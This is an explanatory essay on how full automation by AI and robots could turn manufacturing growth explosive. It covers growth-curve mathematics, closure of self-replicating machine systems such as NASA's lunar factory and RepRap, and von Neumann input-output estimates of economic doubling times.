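# How manufacturing capacity could pass from slow to explosive growth

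## Capacity that produces more capacity

Manufacturing capacity is the quantity of physical goods that existing plant, machines and infrastructure can produce in a year. Production is the quantity they do produce, which can fall in a recession even if no factory closes. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines an American plant's capacity as the greatest output it can maintain on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to run the capital in place. If an industry's production index is 100 and its plants run at 80 per cent of capacity, its capacity index is 100/0.8, or 125.

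Capital goods, such as machine tools, factories, power plants and robots, are things people produce to make other things. National statistics usually count them together with houses and software. By that wider definition, Britain's capital stock grew 1.8 per cent in a year to £6.1 trillion in 2025, according to the official figures in ABC Money's *UK net capital stock grows 1.8% to £6.1 trillion in 2025* (2026). Annual growth averaged 2.5 per cent before the 2008 financial crisis.

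A growth rate is the increase over a period divided by the level at its start. The doubling time is often easier to picture. At a constant continuous rate g, a quantity doubles in 0.693/g years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). American manufacturing capacity grew by about 2 per cent a year on average from 1972 to 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), a rate that doubles capacity every 35 years. From 2023 to 2026 it grew by half a per cent a year, which would double it in roughly 140 years. Ten years of growth at 2 per cent makes capacity about 22 per cent larger, while doubling every year for ten years would make it 1,024 times larger.

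### Why the loop turns slowly today

Some capital goods make more capital goods. A lathe cuts parts for other lathes, and a steel mill rolls the beams for the next steel mill. Let K be the stock of capital, b the output that each unit of capital yields in a year, s the share of output that goes into new capital, and d the share of the stock that wears out. Then

dK/dt = (sb − d)K

and the stock grows at the rate sb − d. Take some round figures, chosen only to show the mechanism: capital yields half its own value in output each year, 8 per cent of it wears out, and owners reinvest a fifth of what it yields. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.08, or 2 per cent a year. If the owners reinvested everything, the same machines would grow at 42 per cent a year and double in about 20 months.

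People have to eat, of course, so nobody reinvests everything. But there is a deeper reason why the loop turns slowly, which is that b does not hold still when capital grows and the workforce does not. A second lathe is of little use to a machinist who can run only one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard formula for this,

Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3

where Y is output, L the number of workers and A the level of technology. Double the machines and keep the workers, and output rises by only 23 per cent (2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23). Each machine now yields 38 per cent less than before. As the stock goes on growing, the yield goes on falling, until new investment only just covers wear and the expansion stops. After that, further growth has to come from a larger workforce or better technology.

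If the number of workers doubles along with the number of machines, output doubles too, output per machine stays the same, and the loop can repeat at full speed. The obstacle has always been that, as Binder (2026) puts it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, "you cannot manufacture new workers". Extra factories would stand empty, so about four-fifths of American output goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If a machine could do a worker's job at a competitive cost, investment could increase labour (L) in the same way that it increases capital (K). Erdil and Besiroglu call such labour "accumulable".

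Their formula is crude because it adds surgeons and welders into a single labor term, L. Binder prefers to count the physical quantities each industry buys from the others. In both approaches, the workforce slows growth because it cannot multiply as capital can.

### Four ways to get a sudden take-off

At least four different processes can produce a chart of output that runs flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. They imply quite different futures, and the doubling time is the best way to tell them apart.

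| Process | Equation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | dA/dt = kA | constant |
| Fast sector in a slow economy | A = S·e^(at) + F·e^(bt), with b > a | falls from about 0.693/a to 0.693/b, then stays there |
| Rising growth rate | dA/dt = kA^r, with r > 1 | keeps falling |
| S-curve | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M) | nearly constant at first, then lengthens until growth stops at M |

Plain exponential growth follows A₀·e^(kt), a curve with no sudden change anywhere in it. Its so-called "knee", the point where it seems to turn upwards, moves when the vertical scale changes, as the physicist Theodore Modis points out in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Suppose something doubles every year from a start of 1. On a chart that ends after ten years, at 1,024, the line stays near the bottom until about year seven, when it reaches an eighth of the chart's height. If the chart is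 extended to twenty years, the value at year seven is too small to see, and the line reaches an eighth of the height in year seventeen. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same vertical distance, the whole curve is a straight line.

A fast-growing sector inside a slow-growing economy produces a real bend in the growth curve, even if neither sector speeds up. If the slow part starts at size S and grows at rate a, and the fast part starts at a much smaller size F and grows at a higher rate b, they are equal in size after ln(S/F)/(b − a) years. The total grows at close to a while the fast part is small and at close to b once it is large. On a logarithmic chart, this gives two nearly straight stretches with a bend between them, and the bend stays at the same date whatever the scale.

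American industry in 2026 offers a mild example. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* traces almost all of the recent growth in US productive capacity to the makers of computers, communications equipment and semiconductors. These makers account for about 3 per cent of manufacturing output, and capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. The Business Times' *Motor vehicles, AI investment lift US factory production in October* reported first estimates that output of semiconductors and related components was 15.3 per cent higher in October than a year earlier, compared with 2.2 per cent for manufacturing as a whole. This fast growth resembles that of a self-copying loop, but the sector isn't one because it still needs workers and imported parts.

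When a process's growth rate rises with its size, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. With r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(k(T − t)), and each doubling takes half as long as the last, for example 20 years, then 10, then 5, and so on. These intervals add up to 40 years, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date T. The curve is a hyperbola, and it bends upwards the whole way on a logarithmic chart.

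World population followed such a curve for a long time. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to it that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The fit was reasonable, and Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* dates the start of hyperbolic growth to about 1700. But newer data diverged from the 1960 curve around 2000, as a physics blog shows in *End of the world in 2026?*, and the predicted date has now passed.

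No physical quantity reaches infinity, so a formula of this kind has to fail before T, though it can still describe a large part of the growth before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a paper about AI improving AI, makes two further points that hold for any feedback loop. First, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, as in dA/dt = A·log(A). Second, if each trip round the loop always takes at least some minimum time, the quantity cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each trip adds. For factories, the minimum would be something like the time it takes to build a plant and start it up.

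An S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential early on, because the two are almost identical there. The S-curve's formula is M/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and t₀ the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. When the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the curve's value. At 1 per cent of the ceiling that gap is about 1 per cent, which is smaller than the error in most economic data. Modis takes a gap of 15 per cent as the point where nobody could confuse the two, and the curve gets there at 13 per cent of its ceiling. In one of his examples, cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted about as well as an S-curve, so more than ninety years of data were not enough to tell which it was.

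Modis argues from this case and two others, Moore's law and world population, that by the time an explosive trend begins to have a serious impact on society, its ceiling is at most about 14 times higher. Three cases cannot establish that as a rule. Early data don't show whether the ceiling is near or far, and a process with a ceiling a thousand times above its present level has room for about ten doublings. Whether there is a ceiling, and where, depends on materials, energy and demand.

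### Explosive growth and the industrial explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times faster than is normal in today's advanced economies. Their threshold is a year in which gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces, exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak. Using the peak excludes recoveries, such as a 40 per cent rebound after a collapse. At 30 per cent growth a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years. Some economists reserve the term for a growth rate that rises without bound, as in hyperbolic growth. An economy that doubled every year forever would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold but not this stricter definition.

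Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar introduced the term "industrial explosion" in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. The term refers to a rapid increase in physical production once robot factories build more and better robot factories. An array of machines across many factories, some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, can together reproduce the whole array, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The array grows at a constant rate if the technology stays the same, and at twice that rate if robots become twice as easy to make.

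So an industrial explosion could pass through several of the shapes in the table. Automated factories would begin as a small, fast-growing sector in a slow-growing economy. Once they made up most of production, total production would grow exponentially, or faster if the machines kept getting cheaper. Eventually some limit would slow the growth, giving the curve an S shape.

The two terms also use different units, since gross world product is measured in money and an industrial explosion in tonnes, kilowatt-hours and numbers of machines. Binder does not convert his results into GDP because, he argues, goods would become so cheap that today's prices would no longer be a guide. Physical capacity could therefore double in a year in which measured world product grew by less than the 30 per cent threshold.

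### The argument in four premises

The case for an industrial explosion runs as follows.

1. Machines can do all the work of making machines.
2. The loop that results is fast: the machines can reproduce their own number in about a year, or not much longer.
3. The owners put enough of the output back into more machines.
4. No scarce input stops the process early.

If all four hold, manufacturing capacity grows explosively for some number of doublings.

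The premise that machines do all the work is the only one that requires a new technology. Binder argues that the missing part is control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than any human arm for over half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He reasons that an AI that could do every job a person can do from a desk could also operate such machinery. If he is wrong and some essential step still needs human hands, L returns to the formula and slows growth by an amount that depends on how large the step is.

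How fast this loop grows is an empirical question that depends on how much capital each industry needs and how long that capital takes to build. Binder calculates from US government data that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year. If industries need too much capital, or it takes too long to build, capacity would still compound but not explosively.

Owners choose how much of their output to reinvest, and governments can influence that choice. Binder expects rivalry between countries and between companies to keep reinvestment high. A commenter under his earlier series, *The AI industrial explosion*, asked who would be buying a car every other day, which is a fair question as long as people decide what the machines are for. Consumption alone slows the growth but doesn't stop it, because the output that owners reinvest still compounds.

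Scarce inputs would turn the growth curve into an S. Erdil and Besiroglu list land and energy among the inputs that investment may not be able to increase quickly. Binder thinks minerals would be plentiful enough but oil would run short. The premise requires only that capacity can double several times before it reaches a resource limit.

The conclusion is conditional, which people on both sides sometimes forget. *The AI industrial explosion* claims that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. This is nearly right and helps locate the disagreement, but it leaves out anyone who accepts that full automation will happen and expects laws or consumers to hold back reinvestment.

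The argument also provides no date, because it covers only what would follow once machines could do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that figure. Binder is much more confident about the growth that would follow, but writes that no one knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

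## Closure: when a set of machines can copy itself

The first premise of the argument, that machines can do all the work of making machines, is a claim about closure. Closure is the degree to which a set of machines can copy itself without outside supplies. A bakery has almost none, because its ovens and mixers can't make more ovens and mixers. A well-equipped machine shop has much more, since its lathes and mills can cut most of the parts for other lathes and mills. World industry has even more, but it still depends on human labor.

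### Von Neumann's automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously whether a machine could copy itself. One objection was that this is logically impossible, because the machine would need a description of itself to build a copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

According to the account in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape of instructions. The machine picks up parts, checks each against the tape, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape onto the offspring's blank one and switches the offspring on. It uses the tape twice, first following its instructions and then copying them without interpreting them,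 so the tape has to describe only the machine's body. Von Neumann later moved the idea onto a grid of squares, each in one of 29 possible states, and proved that a self-copying pattern could exist there.

Von Neumann wanted machines that could do useful work as well as reproduce, according to the history *From Idea to Reality*, and an industrial explosion would need such machines. But his proof showed only that self-reproduction is logically possible. The machine in the sea of parts finds those parts ready-made. He set aside force and energy, and he never fully designed the machine or built it, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He also saw that the problem becomes trivial if the machine is given too much ready-made. NASA's team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into a second, otherwise complete robot, when nearly all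 the work of making the second robot was done elsewhere.

### What the machines have to supply

So a claim that machines can copy themselves means little without a list of what they receive from outside. The NASA team, which met at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980, asked about closure of matter, energy and information. If matter is split into parts and materials, and labour is added, there are five questions:

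- Can the machines make every part they contain, down to the screws?
- Can they extract and refine every material that goes into those parts?
- Can they generate enough energy, and build the power plants that provide it?
- Do they have the information (designs, software, supervision) to run every process?
- Can they do all the labour of handling, assembly, installation and repair?

The machines also have to make enough of everything, fast enough. A closed set still takes in sunlight and ore from outside, but its machines collect them without help.

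Adding a machine to make a missing part can lengthen the list of parts needed, because that machine has parts of its own. Suppose each part on the list adds, on average, q new kinds of part. A list of N kinds then grows to N(1 + q + q² + …), or N/(1 − q) if q is below 1. At q = 0.5 the list doubles, and at q = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If q is 1 or more, the list grows forever, and no finite set of machines can make all its own parts. NASA argued that q is below 1 for real machinery, since most machines contain the same shafts, motors and wiring in different sizes, and one machine tool can make many kinds of part.

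World industry shows that a complete set exists, as long as people supply the labour and much of the information. The first premise is that AI and robots can take over those two contributions. That requires less than inventing a self-copying device from scratch, because the factories only have to copy themselves collectively. The minimum size of a complete set is much less clear, and NASA called it unknown for a self-sufficient machine economy. This size matters because a country that holds only part of the set has to trade for the rest.

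### NASA's lunar factory

The team designed two factories for the Moon, where every kilogram from outside is expensive. One would build whole copies of itself nearby. The other would grow outwards from a 100-tonne "seed". The team estimated the mass of each main component of this second design.

Mining robots would dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate out metals, oxygen and other substances. A fabrication section would cast and laser-cut parts from aluminium, iron and basalt. An assembly section would turn the parts into machines, some of which would join the factory at its edge. A roof of solar cells would grow with the factory. The seed would take a year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across, and would then produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year.

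Both round numbers were trial values. The team picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could carry very roughly that much, and partly because some equipment, such as the acid-leaching plant, is hard to shrink below about a tonne. It took one year as a "strawman" copying time. It then estimated that making 100 tonnes a year would require between 63 and 146 tonnes of machinery, which implies a copying time of roughly eight to eighteen months. These are working months, and the growth tables allow two calendar years for each working year, so the lunar factory's one-year doubling would take two calendar years.

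The tables also show a faster kind of growth, in which new machines start helping before a whole copy is complete. If N units work together on the next unit, it takes 1/N of a year, so the factory grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling.

The seed would probably not make all of its own parts. NASA cited earlier studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those studies were of factories that made other products, so they are only indirect evidence about a factory that copies itself.

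For materials, the team itself calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery. Between 2 and 14 kilograms would provide about 90 per cent of what it needs. The amount needed to provide everything depends on the design. A factory with the same mix of materials as American industry, which uses 84 elements, would have to process 2,984 kilograms. The team's lunar design uses only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms. Designers can therefore greatly reduce the soil required for closure by avoiding rare elements. Closure would be easier on Earth anyway, because mines here work ores in which the rare elements are already concentrated.

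### Starting with an incomplete set

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a lunar industry that begins with machines that cannot copy themselves and improves over six generations. The first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth could operate by remote control. It builds a cruder second generation from poor alloys, 2.5 times as heavy for the same job. Later generations recover the lost quality and add plastics, better metals, electronics and finally chips.

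In the fast version of the model, rockets deliver 41 tonnes and the industry ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment. A slower version needs only 12 tonnes of deliveries over about 20 years but ends with 156 tonnes of equipment. In both versions, chips are the last parts to be made on the Moon. Generations three to six are supposed to make 90, 95, 99 and 100 per cent of their electronics there. When Metzger and colleagues removed local chip production from the model, the mass of chips that rockets had to deliver grew exponentially with the industry.

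No unit in this industry copies itself, because one laboratory can make chips for every site and ship them out. Metzger and colleagues therefore avoid the word "self-replicator", and point out that businesses and industries on Earth don't copy themselves as complete sets either.

The results depend heavily on printer speed, since copying time is roughly the mass of the machines divided by the mass they produce in a year. In the base case each printer makes half a kilogram an hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, and at that speed a generation could take ten years to build the next. Casting would be quicker than printing. The model is a spreadsheet of assumed rates, so it is better evidence about which rates matter than about what would happen on the Moon.

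### A printer that makes half its own parts

RepRap is a 3D printer designed to print as much of itself as possible. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells (2009) used one to make a set of parts, assembled them into a second printer, and had that printer make one of its own parts. This is slight evidence against the old idea that a machine can only make machines worse than itself.

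The printer made 48 per cent of its own parts, by number, excluding fasteners. Sells thought 67 per cent was possible soon, and 94 per cent once the machine had extra tool heads for resin, conductive alloy and flexible polymer. It would be much longer before the printer could make motors, cable, the heating element and some of the electronics. The project's website, RepRap, later gave a figure of 70 per cent.

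Percentages like these depend on what one counts. A count of parts gives a motor the same weight as a plastic bracket, and it leaves out the plastic, the electricity, the computer and the person who assembles the printer. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, therefore call the machine an "assisted" replicator, and they knew of no artificial machine that could copy itself from raw materials without help. They planned for people to assemble new printers because printers make useful things, much as bees pollinate clover because it provides nectar. About 4,500 machines existed after two and a half years.

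By 2016, when Hackaday published *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong*, hardly any owners of 3D printers were using them to print more printers, because specialised factories could mass-produce the machines for much less than it cost to make one at home. An automated economy would face the same costs, so it would probably look more like today's supply chains, with specialised factories supplying one another, than like a group of identical machines copying themselves.

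### The growth threshold

Even complete closure doesn't guarantee growth, because machines wear out. In the equation for the loop, capital grows at the rate sb − d, where sb is the new capital that each unit of existing capital adds in a year and d is the share that wears out. An average machine lasts 1/d years and adds sb/d machines in that time, so capital grows by itself only if sb/d is greater than one.

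Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and structures 2 to 4 per cent, according to the US data in *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the first part of Binder's earlier series. If equipment wears out at 20 per cent a year, it must produce its own replacement in less than five years for the stock to grow. NASA's lunar seed, with a copying time of about a year, is well within that limit. A lunar industry with slow printers might not grow at all. If a generation took ten years to build one successor of the same size, and equipment wore out at 10 per cent a year, production would only just replace what was lost. The required copying speed is a little lower than these rates imply, because they include obsolescence, and an old-fashioned lathe can still cut parts. Von Neumann's model of an expanding economy extends the same test to many industries that supply one another.

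### If people still do one task in twenty

Production can grow a great deal without complete closure. Suppose a source that cannot expand used to provide all of some input, and each unit of output now needs only a fraction m as much from that source. The same supply can then support 1/m times as much output.

Binder applies this to labour. If machines take over 19 of every 20 tasks, m is 0.05. The workers they free can all move to the remaining task, so output can rise 20-fold before workers run short. That is 4.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, engineers would have a little over four years to automate the last task, and Binder thinks they probably would succeed.

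Twentyfold is the upper limit, however. It assumes that the tasks took equal amounts of work to begin with and that every freed worker can do the one that is left. If only a fraction f of them can, the limit falls to (m + f(1 − m))/m:

| Share of work left to people (m) | All freed workers can do it | Half can | One in ten can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 5.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
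| 5% | 20-fold | 10.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 50.5-fold | 10.9-fold |

Binder's figure is about right if the last task is one most people can do, such as carrying crates. But few people can align the optics of a chip-making machine, and if that were the last task, output might not even triple before a shortage of trained people held it back.

Growth beyond the limit is possible, but only as fast as the outside supply grows or m shrinks. To keep doubling every year with the same workforce, an economy would have to halve the human share every year, from 5 per cent to 2.5 and then 1.25. The lunar plan for electronics similarly cuts the imported share from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 1, which raises the limit from 10-fold to 20-fold and then to 100-fold.

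*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* draws a similar conclusion from models of economic growth. In the long run, the task whose productivity grows most slowly sets the growth rate, but partial automation can cause a temporary burst of explosive growth. How long the burst lasts depends on how quickly the tasks left to people disappear. Forethought expects them to disappear gradually, with people keeping the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over robots.

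### Chips, bearings and precision tools

Electronics appears on every list of parts that are hard for a set of machines to make for itself. NASA's list also includes ball bearings and precision instruments, and Sells's includes motors. Most of these items weigh little, so measuring closure by mass makes them look unimportant. But no robot works without them, and the equipment that makes chips is heavy and specialised.

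Precision machine tools are also difficult to make because cutting takes large forces, which is why Jones and colleagues rejected machining for RepRap. A machining centre needs a massive cast base to resist these forces and limit vibration. A small self-copying device can't easily make such a base, but a foundry can, which is another advantage of a network of factories.

All this equipment already exists on Earth, so the question is how quickly the industries that make it could expand. In the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, a reader thought advanced chips were plausibly the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because chip-making is very complex and has long lead times that extra spending might not overcome. Binder replied that chips are a fairly small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that a larger chip industry could make up for slow deliveries,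 though he had not investigated the issue in detail.

Binder and the reader were partly addressing different questions. Binder's reply concerns an economy that already has the right mix of factories for fast growth. The reader was worried about how to reach that mix from today's chip plants. Even a small share of total capital could delay that transition if it is the slowest to build.

### What factory robots can do in 2026

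For decades, engineers had to program every motion of an industrial arm in advance, at great expense, because the arm could not see or adapt. Jones and colleagues wrote in 2011 that machines struggled with handling tasks that are easy for a small child. By August 2026, Binder could cite robots that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Their control systems learn from recordings of people operating the robots remotely.

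How much labour such robots could save depends on how often they fail and who deals with the failures. Suppose a robot packs parts into boxes and gets 99 in 100 right. If a job took 100 such steps and nobody corrected mistakes, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. If a person fixed every failure, and each fix took as long as packing a part by hand, people would still do 1 per cent of the work. By the 1/m rule, the same staff could then pack 100 times as many parts. But packing is only a small part of what a factory does, and repairing a seized press or wiring a new production line is much less repetitive.

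Binder doesn't think robot hands are the obstacle. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and today's robot hands are better. He argues that production demands dexterity because engineers planned it around human hands, and that a robot's tools could be fixed directly to its arm. This is plausible for new factories, but somebody has to build the first ones with today's tools and workers. The machines would also need AI to control them, and Binder, who had tried and failed to automate his own job, wrote that current systems were not close to doing everything a person can do.

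## The fastest rate at which an economy can copy itself

The second premise of the argument is that machines doing all the work could double their number in about a year. Looking at a single factory can't settle this, because a robot plant contains presses, wiring and a concrete floor, each of which comes from an industry with its own equipment.

Economists can trace these purchases through the whole economy with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry to produce its output. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years about what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, assembles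 the answers into tables. This takes years, so the latest detailed tables cover 2017.

Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. A carmaker uses up steel with every car but keeps its stamping presses from year to year. To make 10 per cent more cars, it has to buy 10 per cent more steel every year, but it has to buy the extra 10 per cent of presses only once. The growth rate depends on both kinds of input.

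### An economy of machines and steel

A hypothetical economy that makes only machines and steel illustrates the calculation. Making a machine takes one machine working for a year, plus a tonne of steel, which itself takes half a machine-year to make. Each new machine therefore takes 1.5 machine-years in total. If the machines are used only to make more machines and the steel for them, their number grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or 0.67, a year. If 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 1/1.5 − 0.05 = 0.62 a year, and the number of machines doubles in 1.1 years.

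The economy can grow this fast only if it divides its machines between the two jobs in the right proportion:

| Share of machines that make machines | Net growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 67% | 0.62 | 1.1 years |
| 80% | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.6 years |

The economy uses everything it produces only when two machines make machines for every one that makes steel. If the machines are split evenly between the two jobs, steel piles up unused. If 90 per cent of them make machines, most of those stand idle for lack of steel.

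In this example, better furnaces that halved the machine time for a tonne of steel would raise the growth rate to 1/1.25 − 0.05, or 0.75. Running every machine for twice as many hours would raise it much more, to 2/1.5 − 0.05, or 1.28, if the machines still wore out at 5 per cent a year. The stock would then double in six and a half months.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The general version of this calculation comes from von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), the English translation of a paper he published in German in 1937. In von Neumann's economy, industries make goods mainly from one another's products, and the supply chains can be circular, as when steelmakers use machines and machine makers use steel. He asked how fast such an economy could grow while keeping its goods in the same proportions.

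With input-output data, the condition for steady growth is a balance between what each industry makes and where its product goes. If people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade, then

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output. A gives the goods that industries use up for each unit of output, and B gives the capital goods they hold for each unit of annual output. D gives what they need each year to replace worn-out capital. If everything grows at the rate λ, industries must also add λBx of new capital each year.

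Rearranging the balance gives

Mx = (1/λ)x, where M = (I − A − D)⁻¹B

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. M adds up all the capital that each product requires, including the capital of its suppliers and of their suppliers. The equation asks for a mix of outputs that M multiplies by a single number without changing its proportions. Mathematicians call such a mix an eigenvector and the number its eigenvalue.

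Many eigenvectors contain negative entries, which would mean negative tonnes of steel. If the industries all depend on one another, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one eigenvector, up to scale, has only positive entries, and that it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The maximum self-reproduction rate is 1 divided by that eigenvalue. In the machine-and-steel economy, the largest eigenvalue is 1.62 years, so the maximum rate is 0.62 a year, and the mix is one tonne of steel for every machine.

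An economy with any other mix can make some goods faster for a while, but it can't keep every industry growing faster than this rate, because some input will run short. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* shows that the growth rate in von Neumann's model also equals the interest rate when owners reinvest all their profits, and is lower if they consume some. An economy that could grow at 0.6 a year would therefore have an interest rate of 0.6 a year, which would make delays very expensive.

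### The rate for American industry

The first post of *The AI industrial explosion* applies this method to the United States. Binder revised it on 9 May 2026 to treat robots and computing more realistically, which lowered the growth rates somewhat. The calculation assumes full automation but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017.

It divides the economy into 398 sectors. Binder takes the purchases from the BEA's 2017 tables, and the capital and wear from its records of fixed assets. Those records split each industry's holdings into about 60 types, such as trucks, metalworking machinery and warehouses. Because private industry also depends on public roads, water systems and power plants, he adds $7.1 trillion of public assets to about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures. The capital figures are less detailed than the purchases because they are divided into only about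 70 broad industries, so a maker of machine tools gets the same capital per dollar of output as every other machinery maker.

With free labour and today's working hours, the maximum rate is 0.61 a year. An economy growing at that continuous rate would be 84 per cent larger after one year and would double in 1.1 years.

Binder assumes that a humanoid robot body built to replace workers would cost $30,000 in mass production and do the work of about four full-time employees, because it would hardly ever stop. At $30 an hour, it would produce about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The $30,000 price is a forecast, and existing full-size robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although Unitree sells a child-sized one for about $13,500 and Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000.

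Every automated worker also needs computing power. Binder starts from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could plausibly match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times as many. It can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server could replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and would pay for itself in under three weeks if each worker costs $70,000 a year.

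These costs enter the model as two extra industries. The robot industry buys a blend of what the makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment buy now. The computing industry owns the data centres and sells their services to everybody else. The results, as rates per year with doubling times in brackets, are:

| Use of plant and equipment | Free labour | Priced labour | Robots and computing ten times dearer |
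|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full output within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

The levels of use come mostly from a Census Bureau survey that asks factories how much they could make, including in a national emergency with staff on every shift. Binder expects an automated economy to run somewhere between the bottom two rows. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces and motors would still have to cool.

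Longer hours might also wear equipment out faster. The calculation assumes that machines lose the same share of their value each year however many hours they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the round-the-clock rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower, and the rate with no downtime about 9 points lower. Neither reduction would change the doubling time much.

The fastest-growing mix of industries differs greatly from today's American economy. Construction makes up 19.5 per cent of output, compared with 4.7 per cent today, machinery 17.1 per cent, compared with 1.1, and primary metals 6.7 per cent, compared with 0.6. Robot makers account for only 1.4 per cent and data centres for 0.5 per cent. These shares are based on current prices, which would shift as the economy changed, so they are only rough estimates.

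### If machine labour stays expensive

In Binder's table, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips slows growth considerably. At today's working hours, the growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This fits poorly with his statement in August 2026 that even such a rise would not affect the growth rate significantly. Growth would still be explosive by the usual threshold of 30 per cent a year.

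The tenfold case is also less extreme than it sounds. It assumes a robot body costs $300,000, close to what full-size robots cost now. The third post of *The AI industrial explosion* gives a central estimate for the cost of machine labour of roughly 8 per cent of the human wage, so ten times that would be about 80 per cent. The right-hand column therefore describes an economy in which machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace.

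The cost could be higher still. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation spans four orders of magnitude, so its top could be a hundred times the central figure. In Binder's results, each multiple of the central cost adds about a tenth of a year to the doubling time. If that continued, robots and computing at a hundred times the central cost would give a doubling time of about 11 years. But such machines would cost several times as much as human workers, so few firms would want them. Full automation at a competitive cost would not have arrived yet, and the loop would not start until machines became cheaper.

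### Other countries, other tables

The first post of *The AI industrial explosion* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 data on 45 sectors. Germany has the lowest rate, 0.39 a year, a doubling time of 1.8 years. Japan's rate is 0.50 and France's is 0.68. Excluding Britain and Ireland, the average is 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years.

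Binder leaves those two out because their figures look wrong. Britain's rate is 0.92, which seems to result from poor data on its capital stock. Ireland's is 1.14 because multinational companies book profits there on goods they make elsewhere, so the country appears to produce a lot with very few factories. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing from the list.

Dividing an economy into broader sectors tends to give a lower rate. For the United States, with free labour and current hours, the rate is 0.54 with 45 sectors, 0.57 with 71 sectors (in the second post of *The AI industrial explosion*), and 0.61 with the full 398. A broad sector averages fast-growing parts with slow ones, while a detailed table lets the model expand only the parts that are needed. Since the international figures rely on broad sectors, the true rates may be slightly higher. Agreement among rich countries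 is some evidence that the American result is not an accident of the data, although these countries all make steel and machinery in much the same way and their statisticians follow similar rules.

### Waiting for factories to open

All these rates assume that new capital starts work at once. In practice, a company that orders a factory has to wait for it, and the materials already committed produce nothing during this delay, called the construction lag.

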